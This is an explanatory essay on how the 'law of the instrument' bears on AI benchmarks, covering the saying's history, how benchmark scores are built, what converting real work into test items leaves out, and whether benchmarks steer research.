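# The law of the instrument in AI evaluation: benchmark scores and real work

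## What is the law of the instrument, and how does it bear on AI benchmarks?

The law of the instrument is the observation that people tend to pick problems that suit a tool they know, and to describe other problems as though they suited it too. In its popular form, everything looks like a nail to someone with only a hammer. The saying dates from the 1960s, when a philosopher and a psychologist used it to warn scientists about their choice of methods.

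In artificial intelligence, the instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and officials use the scores as a guide to what the model can do. Real work rarely arrives as a list of questions with an answer key, so someone has to convert it into that form. If the law of the instrument applies here, people will tend to reshape the work to suit the benchmark.

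### Where the hammer came from

Abraham Kaplan, a professor of philosophy at UCLA, gave the law its name. Quote Investigator's *Mark Twain?*, a history of the saying, found its earliest close match in a journal's report of Kaplan's speech at the banquet of an educational research conference in February 1962: "Give a boy a hammer and everything he meets has to be pounded." Kaplan meant that a method isn't right for a scientist's next problem just because the scientist has it to hand or has trained in it for years. In his 1964 book *The Conduct of Inquiry*, he repeated the line and added that scientists word their problems so that the solutions call for the techniques they are already good at. This is harder to spot than the use of an obviously unsuitable method, because the problem has been reworded to fit the technique.

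The version closest to the modern saying comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's *The Psychology of Science* (1966). Maslow first describes an elaborate automatic car-washing machine that washed cars beautifully but could do nothing else, and treated anything that got into it as another car. He then supposes that anyone whose only tool is a hammer will be tempted "to treat everything as if it were a nail". His complaint is only about what people put into the machine, since it worked well as a car wash.

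Maslow held this view as early as 1946. *Problem-Centering vs. Means-Centering in Science*, published that year, lists mistakes scientists make when they care too much about method, such as fitting problems to techniques and valuing quantification for its own sake. He gives a personal reason in the preface to the 1966 book, which Flis quotes at length in *When I heard the learn'd psychologist*. Maslow's training had served him well enough until he began to ask new questions about "the higher reaches of human nature", and then he had to invent other methods.

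Psychologists applied the idea to computers almost at once. Tomkins and Messick (1963), in *Computer simulation of personality*, collected the papers of a June 1962 conference on using programs to model the mind. In the first chapter, published three years before Maslow's book, Silvan Tomkins wrote that people adapt jobs to tools when they should do the reverse, and that someone with a hammer tends to look for nails. Because a computer has a memory and no feelings, he expected its owner to be more likely to study remembering and problem solving than loving and hating. Robert Abelson complained at about the same time that computer work had made no room for "hot" cognition, meaning thought about things that people care about. Wilson (1999), in *Critical/cognition*, reports that the simulation of emotion and personality did not survive in later AI and resurfaced as a research priority in the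 1990s. This partly supports Tomkins's prediction, but it does not prove that the computer was the cause, and Wilson also argues that psychologists of thinking never dropped emotion altogether.

In the same 1963 book, the psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby gave the first defence of the hammer. He cited the law and granted that the computer program might be the hammer of the day, but replied that "it must be tried", because nobody can settle its value by reasoning alone. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) described one such program, which answered interview questions as a paranoid patient would, and proposed to judge it by whether people could tell it from a real patient. Colby (1974) reported that the program had passed tests of this kind.

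But sympathetic critics complained that builders of such programs had paid too little attention to how well a model matched the process it modeled. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby's group acknowledged the complaint and admitted that nobody had yet given a satisfying reply. A program can produce a convincing interview without working like a paranoid mind, and the test checks only the interview. Colby was right that a tool deserves a trial, but the trial needs a standard from outside the tool, which is hard to find.

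### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmarks became the standard tool of AI partly because researchers had so often failed to deliver what they promised. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Projects like this fell far short of their goals. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for much of the work, needed to find out whether researchers were making any progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers worked on the same concrete problem with public data, and DARPA judged their programs on data the builders had not seen.

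Freiesleben and Zezulka say a benchmark of this type has four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Language model benchmarks often come without training data, which leaves a task set, a scoring rule and a public comparison. Some also have a pass mark, a score above which a system counts as good enough. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) allows for limits on power or response time, and *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) lists running time and energy use as possible metrics alongside accuracy. Two benchmarks with the same questions could therefore rank the same systems differently.

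An invented arithmetic test item shows how a prompt becomes a score. A teacher needs 150 pencils, and the shop sells them in boxes of 12. How many boxes must the teacher buy? The model receives this question, perhaps with an instruction to reason first and finish with a number, and writes a few lines. The right answer is 13, because 12 boxes hold only 144 pencils. A short program grades the reply by comparing its last number with the 13 in the answer key, and records an error if they differ. If the model answers 13 and then adds that the teacher will have 6 pencils left over, the program compares the 6 with the key and marks the correct answer wrong.

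The benchmark then averages over all its items. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's notation, a model *f* faces items *x* with correct answers *y* from an evaluation set *D*, and a metric ℓ turns each reply into an error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If the grader records 70 errors on a 500-item test, the average error is 0.14 and the accuracy is 86%. A misread question, a mistake in division and the grader's own mistake about the leftover pencils each add 1/500 to the average error, so nobody can tell from the average which kind of mistake occurred.

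The 86% goes on a leaderboard beside other models' scores, and if the pass mark is 85%, the model has passed. Money can depend on the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption.

### Benchmark overreach

Benchmark overreach means reading a score as evidence for a wider claim than the test can support. Suppose a firm has 400 old customer emails, each labeled for one of six departments, and a model sends 376 of them to the right department. The director announces that AI can now do 94% of customer support. The 94% figure is correct, and it supports the claim that the model will sort further emails of the same kind about equally well. But the test did not cover other work that support staff do, such as calming people down, issuing refunds and noticing when a polite complaint is really a legal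 threat.

Freiesleben and Zezulka say the modest claim about further emails is safe if the model has not trained on the test emails, if those emails are a fair sample of the ones to come, and if there are enough of them. Wider claims need extra assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend. Psychologists call the support for these wider claims construct validity.

Checking the arithmetic will not catch overreach, because the figures can be consistent and accurate without supporting the claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same fault in AI systems already in use, where people collect observations for one purpose and then treat them as evidence for a different claim. Official guidance on this point is still thin. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*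 that consistent practices for valid evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for people who run evaluations, puts the interpretation of results outside its scope, so an evaluator can follow it fully and give the director an accurate 94% without establishing what that score shows.

### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

People often confuse the law of the instrument with the streetlight effect, which concerns where they look. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark and searches for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Kaplan told the story in the same 1964 book as the hammer example, and called it the principle of the drunkard's search. The drunk looks in the wrong place, but he has not reworded his problem, which is still to find his keys.

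Looking where the light is can also be sensible, depending on what the searcher knows. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a post on the blog The Universe of Disco, points out that someone who knows the wallet fell in the alley is wasting time under the lamp, but someone with no idea where it fell should start under the lamp and be ready to move on. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in Partisan Review (1975) that science can find things only where there is light, and that it is useless to blame science for this so long as scientists stay aware of the darkness outside the circle.

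Weizenbaum had less patience with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who held that human thinking would turn out to rest on simple things. Grief or a religious experience might have refuted the theory, but neither is easy to study in a psychology laboratory. Weizenbaum wrote that Simon was searching under a lamppost "he himself has erected". This is why people confuse the law of the instrument with the story of the drunk who searches where the light is. Unlike the drunk, researchers build their own lamppost, and when they choose where to put it, they also begin to choose the question.

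The streetlight effect in its simple form is easy to find in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that most of AI's effects on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so governments that act only on firm evidence will neglect some issues simply because they are hard to study.

Goodhart's law says that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. This takes time and an incentive, whereas the law of the instrument can affect an evaluation before anyone has seen a score. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that Goodhart's law already applies to language-model benchmarks, because top scores bring papers, citations and press attention, and developers fit their models to the tests. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes such gaming from the neglect of things that are hard to quantify, such as a person's dignity.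 In its example of gaming, ranking hospitals by average patient outcomes may lead them to avoid high-risk patients, even though outcomes are a reasonable thing to measure.

The firm with the emails could fall into each trap separately. Its engineers have spent years building programs that sort text, so they describe customer support as a sorting problem, which is the law of the instrument. They show the streetlight effect when they test on emails because those are already on the server with labels attached, even though they know that the angriest customers telephone. Goodhart's law applies if the firm pays its supplier a bonus for every point above 94 and the supplier tunes the model to the quirks of those 400 emails. Testing on new emails would expose the tuning but still leave out the telephone calls. Adding recordings of the calls would not help much if the engineers still just sorted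 them into six departments.

### What the analogy predicts

Applying Maslow's remark to AI benchmarks is an analogy. Kaplan and Maslow described the habits of scientists in aphorisms, without measurements, and their remarks from the 1960s are weak evidence about AI laboratories now. The cases also differ, because the boy with the hammer is free to put it down, while an AI researcher may know that a benchmark fits a problem badly and still need the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the best existing result. A whole field can therefore behave as if benchmarks were its only tool, even when few of its researchers believe that.

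Some of what AI researchers do closely resembles what Kaplan's boy does with his hammer. Exams for people already existed when language models arrived, and *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found evaluators relying mainly on tests of human performance, from school-style questions to professional examinations. A position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), argues against this practice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) goes further, arguing that benchmarks construct a capability through the way they define the task, rather than revealing it directly. This seems too strong, because a model that solves 430 of 500 arithmetic problems has solved them, whatever anyone calls the skill. But the benchmark's designers do choose the name, and "arithmetic reasoning" covers much more than the problems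 in the test.

If the analogy held, it would have consequences that people could check:

- Subjects with cheap answer keys would attract more benchmarks than their share of real work would justify.
- When researchers turned a job into a benchmark, the parts that a grader cannot score would be the first to go.
- When a benchmark failed, researchers would mostly respond by building another benchmark, even where a field trial or a long interview with users would answer the question better.

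The analogy would be weaker if evaluators regularly started from the job and then chose a method to suit it. There are signs of movement in that direction. In August 2026, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) described a draft method for organizations to assemble their own assessments from several kinds of test, based on their objectives, instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The draft shows what NIST would like evaluators to do, but their habits may be slower to change.

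Even if all those predictions came true, benchmarks might still be good guides. Predicting a protein's shape is a narrow problem with a clear scoring rule, and CASP, a public benchmark challenge, has tested it since 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for models that far outperformed all earlier methods on it. The benchmark scored exactly what biologists wanted. In customer support, the part a program can score may or may not rise and fall with the rest of the job, and the only way to find out is to compare the scores with what happens to the customers.

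## What is left out when real work is turned into a benchmark task?

The firm with the customer emails made its test by keeping one part of the job and dropping the rest. Most benchmark designers are more careful, and they usually have a good reason for each thing they remove. But together, these removals can make the finished task very different from the original work.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a human resources department. After two companies merge, an HR worker has to determine the service dates of a group of employees, the dates from which the company counts their length of service. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some sources may contradict each other, some information may be confidential,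 and a deadline is close, so it matters whom the HR worker approaches first.

Barres and colleagues distinguish technical from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard the work is once the worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from somebody else. A task can have a lot of one and little of the other. An engineer who solves a complex problem from a complete specification faces mostly technical difficulty. A nurse giving a routine dose of medicine faces little technical difficulty, but cannot start until a physician has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it.

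### How the job becomes a test item

In an invented example of the conversion, one of the employees joined the smaller company on 3 June 2013, left in February 2016 and returned that September. The buyer's handbook restarts the count of service after any break in employment. But the merger agreement overrides the handbook and preserves whatever service the smaller company recognized, and that company ignored breaks of less than a year. The employee's service date is therefore 3 June 2013.

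The designer begins by cutting this one task out of the job because it has a clear start and finish. This leaves out the rest of the HR worker's week, including the moment when she noticed that the dates were wrong and decided to deal with them before the payroll queries. Another reason for the cut is to save time, because somebody has to finish a task before the designer can be sure that it is possible. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of them at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used 170 such tasks from software and research work and checked that a person had completed each of them at least once. They say that such tasks usually need much less background knowledge than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

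Then the designer supplies the information, putting the employee's dates and the relevant rules in the prompt. The model doesn't have to discover that the merger agreement covers service at all, or that only the benefits administrator remembers how the smaller company treated breaks. If something were left out, failures would be hard to interpret. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that a test measures guesswork if the grader assumes a file location that the instructions omit. Fairness is another reason to supply everything. METR's page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the group's tasks are self-contained to be fair both to the AI systems and to the people METR pays to attempt them.

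Missing background can account for more of a task's difficulty than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and asked skilled contractors who didn't know the code to fix them. On the issues with comparable times, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue, which called for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models from 2024 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts.

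Next, the designer fixes the goal. "Sort out the service dates" becomes "Give the date from which this employee's service counts under the merger agreement". In the office, the HR worker might first have to ask whether her manager wants the dates for pensions or for holiday entitlement, because the rules could differ. The designer settles this in advance because an answer key is only possible if two competent people would give the same answer. This may help the model considerably. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line, could rediscover scientific findings. The agents tended to do better when the experiment followed a direct, well-specified sequence than when they had to design it in several steps.

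The test also leaves out the need for permission. At the company, the benefits administrator may have to approve the date, and somebody must decide whether the consultant can see the personnel file. In the test, the model answers without anyone's approval, so the test cannot distinguish a model that would ask for permission from one that would go ahead without it. Including an approver would require someone to play the part the same way hundreds of times. Designers commonly use a language model for this, but Barres and colleagues call it an open question whether such stand-ins are valid substitutes for real people.

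In a benchmark task, nothing else changes while the model works, whereas in real work a lawyer might amend an agreement or a former employee might call back with a different story. Kwa and colleagues list this as one difference between their tasks and real ones. Their tasks also involve no other agents and have only loose limits on resources, and one mistake rarely ruins everything. Designers keep the environment fixed because changes would give each model a slightly different test. If an agreement were amended partway through, for example, a slow model might have to deal with the new version when a fast one had already finished.

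The model usually gets one attempt at a benchmark task. At work, an HR worker who sends the administrator a wrong date may hear within the hour that the break was shorter than she thought, and can then correct the date. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) acknowledges that none of its tasks involve exchanges with a person. Allowing corrections would reveal part of the answer, and scores would depend on how helpful the replies were. But leaving out corrections can make a test harder than the job. METR runs each task six times, but because every run starts afresh, this measures how reliably the model succeeds and doesn't test whether it can use a colleague's correction.

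The last step is to choose an outcome that an automatic grader, either a program or an AI model, can check. A short program can check whether the reply gives the date 3 June 2013, but not whether the note in the file would show the next HR worker why the handbook didn't apply. An expert could judge the note, but El Filali and Bedar note that expert grading is too slow and costly for continuous use.

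METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined what an automatic grader misses in software work. Researchers gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, or had untidy formatting. Only four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests, and the researchers thought those four would still need about 26 minutes of repairs each. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The sample is small, and both projects have unusually high standards, so a less demanding project might have accepted some of the work.

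Graders can also be too harsh. *Messier* (2026) collects results from 30 agent benchmarks, including some tasks with a separate result for each of several checks. Rescoring these tasks showed that requiring every check to pass can hide partial progress and substantially change the reported results.

The converted item tests whether a model can apply two rules to three dates. A company that wanted to hand over the whole assignment would still need to know whether the model could find the rules.

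### What 522 benchmarks include

Barres and colleagues sort the missing conditions into six dimensions taken from organization theory. To find out how often benchmarks include them, they collected 522 prominent benchmarks from three sources: 106 from two public indexes that track AI progress, 321 from papers that leading AI conferences had selected for a talk or an award, and 166 that at least two of five major AI companies had reported for their flagship models. Some benchmarks came from more than one source, but the total counts each only once.

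An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then read the paper behind each benchmark, or a web page if there was no paper. For each dimension, the model recorded whether the benchmark's designers mentioned it, whether they claimed to have built it into the benchmark, and whether they measured performance on it separately. The last column of this table shows how many benchmarks had designers who claimed to include each dimension. The merger examples build on the details invented earlier.

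| Dimension | What it covers | In the merger case | Benchmarks (of 522) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other people's activities | Payroll cannot update its records until HR settles the dates | 19 |
| Information structure | Who holds the knowledge, whether sources agree, and whether people can put it into words | The handbook and the merger agreement conflict | 66 |
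| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | The benefits administrator must approve the date | 27 |
| Temporal structure | When things must happen, and in what order | The deadline may pass before the consultant replies | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether people's aims agree, and what consequences they face | The employee gains from an early date, and the company from a late one | 44 |
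| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | A lawyer amends the agreement halfway through | 45 |

Designers claimed at least one of the six conditions for 118 benchmarks (23%), and about half of those had only one. They mentioned at least one condition for 60% of benchmarks, so many of them knew about these conditions but left them out. They measured one separately for 16%. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests built from real professional work, have none of the six because the AI works alone with the materials supplied.

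When benchmarks do include these conditions, they often use simple versions. All 27 benchmarks with an authority structure use formal authority, and 11 of them express it as a written policy or set of rules. Of the 66 with an information structure, only 4 include knowledge held by colleagues. A more tentative part of the analysis found that a grader checks how the agent handled an included condition in only 37% of cases. This fits the prediction that designers would first drop the parts a grader cannot score, although they may also have dropped them because they were expensive to build.

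Organizational conditions are becoming more common in benchmarks. Designers claimed at least one for 1 of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023, and for 42 of the 129 from January to October 2026. Barres and colleagues caution that part of the rise reflects what the indexes track, since recent versions of the indexes favor tests of agents. The conference papers also go back only to 2023, so the older benchmarks come from a different mix of sources. The authors also looked at 523 conference benchmarks that involved games or seemed organizational from their titles and abstracts, and found at least one organizational condition in 77% of them. Researchers do build such tests, but few of the tests become prominent.

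Two of the paper's four authors, including Barres, work for Mercor, which sells expert-made training data and evaluations to AI developers. The company could gain if developers decided they needed richer benchmarks, which makes the accuracy of the labeling more important. The AI model had to support each positive label with an exact quotation, and the authors removed any label whose quotation they couldn't find in the source paper. This guards against invented evidence, but the model could still misread a real quotation or miss a relevant passage.

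Two runs of the coding on 40 benchmarks also agreed on 94% of the labels for what designers claimed, but only 235 of the 3,132 possible labels of this kind were positive. If the 94% counts negative labels too, two coders who gave out positive labels at random at the same rate would agree about 86% of the time. Agreement between two runs of one model shows at most that the model is consistent, and the paper reports no comparison with human coders. The model also labeled benchmarks from their descriptions, so it would have missed conditions that the designers built in but didn't describe. The 23% figure is therefore uncertain, but the true figure would have to be more than double that for most prominent benchmarks to have any organizational content.

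### How AI does on messier tasks

The survey counts conditions but does not show how much they affect an AI system. Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure this a year earlier, using a broader idea they called messiness. They listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder than their tasks. These include whether the task uses up something the agent cannot replace, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, whether the surroundings change, and whether the agent has no ready way to check its answer. Two contractors and a researcher then marked whether each task, except the shortest ones, had each property.

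A task's messiness score is the number of questions answered yes, from 0 to 16. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. The authors thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Longer tasks are harder for AI anyway, and messier tasks tend to be longer, so the authors predicted each task's success rate from its length and measured how far the actual rate was above or below the prediction. Each additional messiness property went with a drop of about 8 percentage points relative to the prediction. On that estimate, a task with a messiness score of 6 would have a success rate 24 points below that of an equally long task with a score of 3. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gaps between actual and predicted rates, so much of what makes a task hard for AI was not among the listed properties.

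However, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, though they remained lower in the messier half throughout.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the paper's headline should have been that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks, because those tasks were the most realistic. He is right that an employer deciding which work to give to AI needs the success rate more than the trend. But the messiest half also contained longer tasks, so the 30% reflects length as well as messiness. The figure is also out of date, since METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete half the time grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper.

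The evidence on the trend has a different weakness, because the messier half of the tasks was not very messy. If no task scored above 8, equal progress on the two halves is weak evidence about work that would score 12. The authors also chose properties they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warn that this may exaggerate the penalty. METR later acknowledged in a note that it had too little data for some analyses of subsets of the tasks, though the note doesn't name this one.

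A task that is messy for people may not be messy for an AI system. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of research papers and replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with useless ones like "final". People's typical time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. The new question left out the name, so o1 searched more widely.

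Later work has not settled whether messy tasks are catching up. In *Messier*, scores on enterprise workflows, such as office processes that run across several systems, remain well below programming scores, which improved the most over the period. This suggests that the gap between tidy and messy work may be growing, but subject matter could explain it just as well, since developers have put a great deal of effort into programming. The METR researchers who read the 15 software submissions saw decent but incomplete progress on goals such as documentation, and thought those skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. The lower success on messy tasks is therefore better established than any difference in the rate of progress.

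### The case for simple tasks

If a designer kept everything in the merger assignment and the model gave the wrong date, it might have misapplied the rule about breaks, the consultant might have refused to talk to it, or it might have relied on the agreement as it stood before the amendment. With the simple item, only the first explanation is possible, so a developer who wants to know whether a new model reasons about rules better than the old one is right to use it. Barres and colleagues accept that holding the organizational setting constant can be essential for identifying technical ability, but they complain that designers rarely say they have done it.

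Simple tasks also cost less, which leaves money for more of them. The METR note describes a trade-off between how realistic tasks are, how diverse they are, and how much they cost to build and run. A designer who hires actors to play the benefits administrator may be able to afford only 10 tasks, too few to compare two similar models.

Simple tasks may be good enough for ranking models, too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) draws about two in five of its tasks from real-world records, such as accident reports, and the rest from existing benchmarks and datasets. The two sets ranked its 24 entries in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, although the tasks from benchmarks were about 10 points harder. But the designers had converted the real-world records into scored tasks as well, so neither set shows how the models would rank in a workplace.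 A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to do the job.

Designers can keep the advantages of a simple task and still learn about the setting by adding one condition at a time. Barres and colleagues recommend this and cite as an example τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Barres helped create. In one version the agent does everything itself, and in the other it has to guide a customer through some of the steps. Adding the customer cut the success rate by 18% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and by 25% for its o4-mini. The designers could measure this effect only because they had the simple version to compare with. A language model played the customer, so the effect of a real one could be larger or smaller.

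## Do benchmarks steer research toward what they can measure?

Some critics argue that benchmarks narrow the whole field because researchers drift toward whatever they can score. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the rewards for a top score shape which systems people try to build. An ability without a benchmark brings no such rewards, so fewer researchers work on it and developers do less to train their models for it. After a while it seems unimportant, which makes it harder to fund a benchmark for it.

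Ehud Reiter describes this loop in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025). He works on AI that writes for patients and had repeatedly seen language models produce upsetting or otherwise inappropriate texts, so he welcomed the greater emotional sensitivity of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. A journalist suggested to him that people consider such abilities less important because standard benchmarks cannot assess them. Reiter suspected the journalist of exaggerating to provoke him. Still, he had been trying and failing to get support for work on benchmarks in this area, and he thought the logic was circular.

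His example also counts against the strongest version of the claim, since GPT-4.5 improved at emotional writing without a standard benchmark for it. The lack of a benchmark may have made people slower to value the improvement, but it didn't prevent the improvement. Reiter also complained that developers were optimizing models for mathematics problems that very few users brought to them. That complaint is less convincing now because, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems, which is worth having even if few customers ask for it.

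### When the test redefines the ability

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can change what researchers mean by an ability, and that this is a more serious problem than neglect. Goodhart's law assumes that the goal stays fixed while the measure stops tracking it, but in Kalaitzidis's account the goal changes too. People first take a good score as evidence of a broad ability, such as learning. They then build systems to raise the score, and eventually "learning" comes to mean whatever raises it. Researchers who have reached this point may mistake a limit of their whole approach for an ordinary engineering problem and respond with more data and longer training.

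His main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who complain that AI systems learn essentially nothing once they are in use. One part of their proposed system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third switches between them. They would judge the system by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language.

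Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both counts without learning in the way the proposal describes. He would add a test that interrupts the feedback a system gets from its surroundings. The interruption should impair learning in a system that learns from that feedback, but have little effect on one that relies on its earlier training.

The extra test would be informative, but whether anyone needs it depends on what they want to know. An employer who wants a machine that picks up new tasks as quickly as a person may not care how it does so. Kalaitzidis would answer that the difference will show up in conditions unlike those of the test. He says this claim would be refuted if standard benchmarks predicted behavior in new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method, but he offers no such comparison. His paper also cannot show that a benchmark changed what anyone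 went on to build, because it examines a proposal. And Dupoux, LeCun and Malik had evidently noticed a limit of the dominant approach, so it was visible to some people in the field.

### Ideas that score badly at first

Some ideas prove useful only long after their invention, and for a different purpose. Biologists call the equivalent in evolution exaptation. For example, bones that once worked the jaws of early mammals later became part of the middle ear. In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that research depends on the same process, and that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" on it. An idea with poor early scores is less likely to survive until somebody finds the use for it.

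New approaches start at a disadvantage because established ones have had years of tuning. Researchers tried neural networks for translation as early as 1997, but statistical methods dominated until computing power, data and training techniques had improved enough. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences that also dates from 1997, gathered citations slowly while researchers favored support vector machines, a rival method that did better on the benchmarks of the time. The LSTM later powered voice assistants.

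These histories show that good ideas can take a long time to be accepted, but not that benchmarks caused the delay. Neural networks around 2000 lacked the data and hardware they needed, so a well-informed judge with no interest in leaderboards might also have preferred support vector machines. A benchmark later helped revive neural networks, when one achieved a breakthrough on the image-recognition test ImageNet in 2012. Lotfi and colleagues also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, which suggests that reviewers could recognize a promising idea without a winning score.

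All these ideas eventually succeeded, and nobody can list the ones that didn't survive. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect many species because they can't tell which will matter. That is a reasonable argument for funding some unfashionable work, but it doesn't establish how large the tax is. They also accept that computing costs and the organization of the industry have narrowed research. They expect the tax to matter more as researchers ask whether AI systems are safe and aligned with human values, because people disagree about what safety and alignment require. If researchers settle early on one measure of safety, they could make steady progress toward the wrong goal.

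### Counting datasets

The best-known attempt to measure concentration is now history, because it covers 2015 to 2020. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used a public catalog called Papers With Code to see which datasets researchers relied on in 133 areas of machine learning, such as face recognition. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. If area papers used *n* datasets, with *xᵢ* uses of dataset *i* and an average of *x̄* uses, the coefficient is

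$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

A value of 0 means that researchers used every dataset equally, and values near 1 mean that almost all of them used the same one. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. For example, if an area had five datasets and 100 uses, split 57, 22, 10, 6 and 5, its corrected value would be 0.60. The median area had the same value in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, they estimated a rise of 0.113 over the period, though the trend was weaker in language processing. Across the whole catalog, datasets from twelve institutions made up more than half of all uses.

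Researchers also borrowed many of their datasets from other problems. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used datasets made for that task. This resembles Kaplan's boy with the hammer, since researchers used a tool made for an old problem on a new one. But a borrowed dataset may suit its new purpose well, and some researchers added new labels before reusing one. Koch and colleagues therefore decline to call borrowing a fault in itself.

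Other counts also show that a few datasets dominate. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that as many papers used the most popular 10% of language datasets as used all the others. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of research on recommender systems, found the same pattern, with about 2.9 datasets per paper.

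*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for how citations and other signs of attention to language model benchmarks were divided among the institutions that made them. This is much higher than the earlier coefficient, but it measures something different, so it doesn't show that concentration has risen since 2020.

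These counts cannot establish that benchmarks steered the research. Researchers may concentrate on a dataset because they already cared about the problem, because the dataset is the best available, or because only a rich institution could afford to collect it. Koch and colleagues say that evidence for benchmarks shaping the research agenda is beyond the scope of their study. The counts also omit abilities that have no dataset, which are central to the complaint, so researchers could stop studying the emotionally appropriate writing that Reiter discusses without changing any of these coefficients.

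In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match a sample of tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, to US occupations. The sampled tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the sample and legal work for 0.3%, although computers could handle most of the tasks in both fields (88% and 70%). Few of the sampled tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

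Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and check. This fits the prediction that subjects whose answers are easy to check would attract more than their share of benchmarks. But benchmark builders also tend to know programming better than management, and they may expect good software agents to help with other kinds of work. The study counted only tests in which an agent acts in an interactive environment, so it would not include a written law exam. It also counted benchmark tasks and did not measure how much research or training went into each kind of work.

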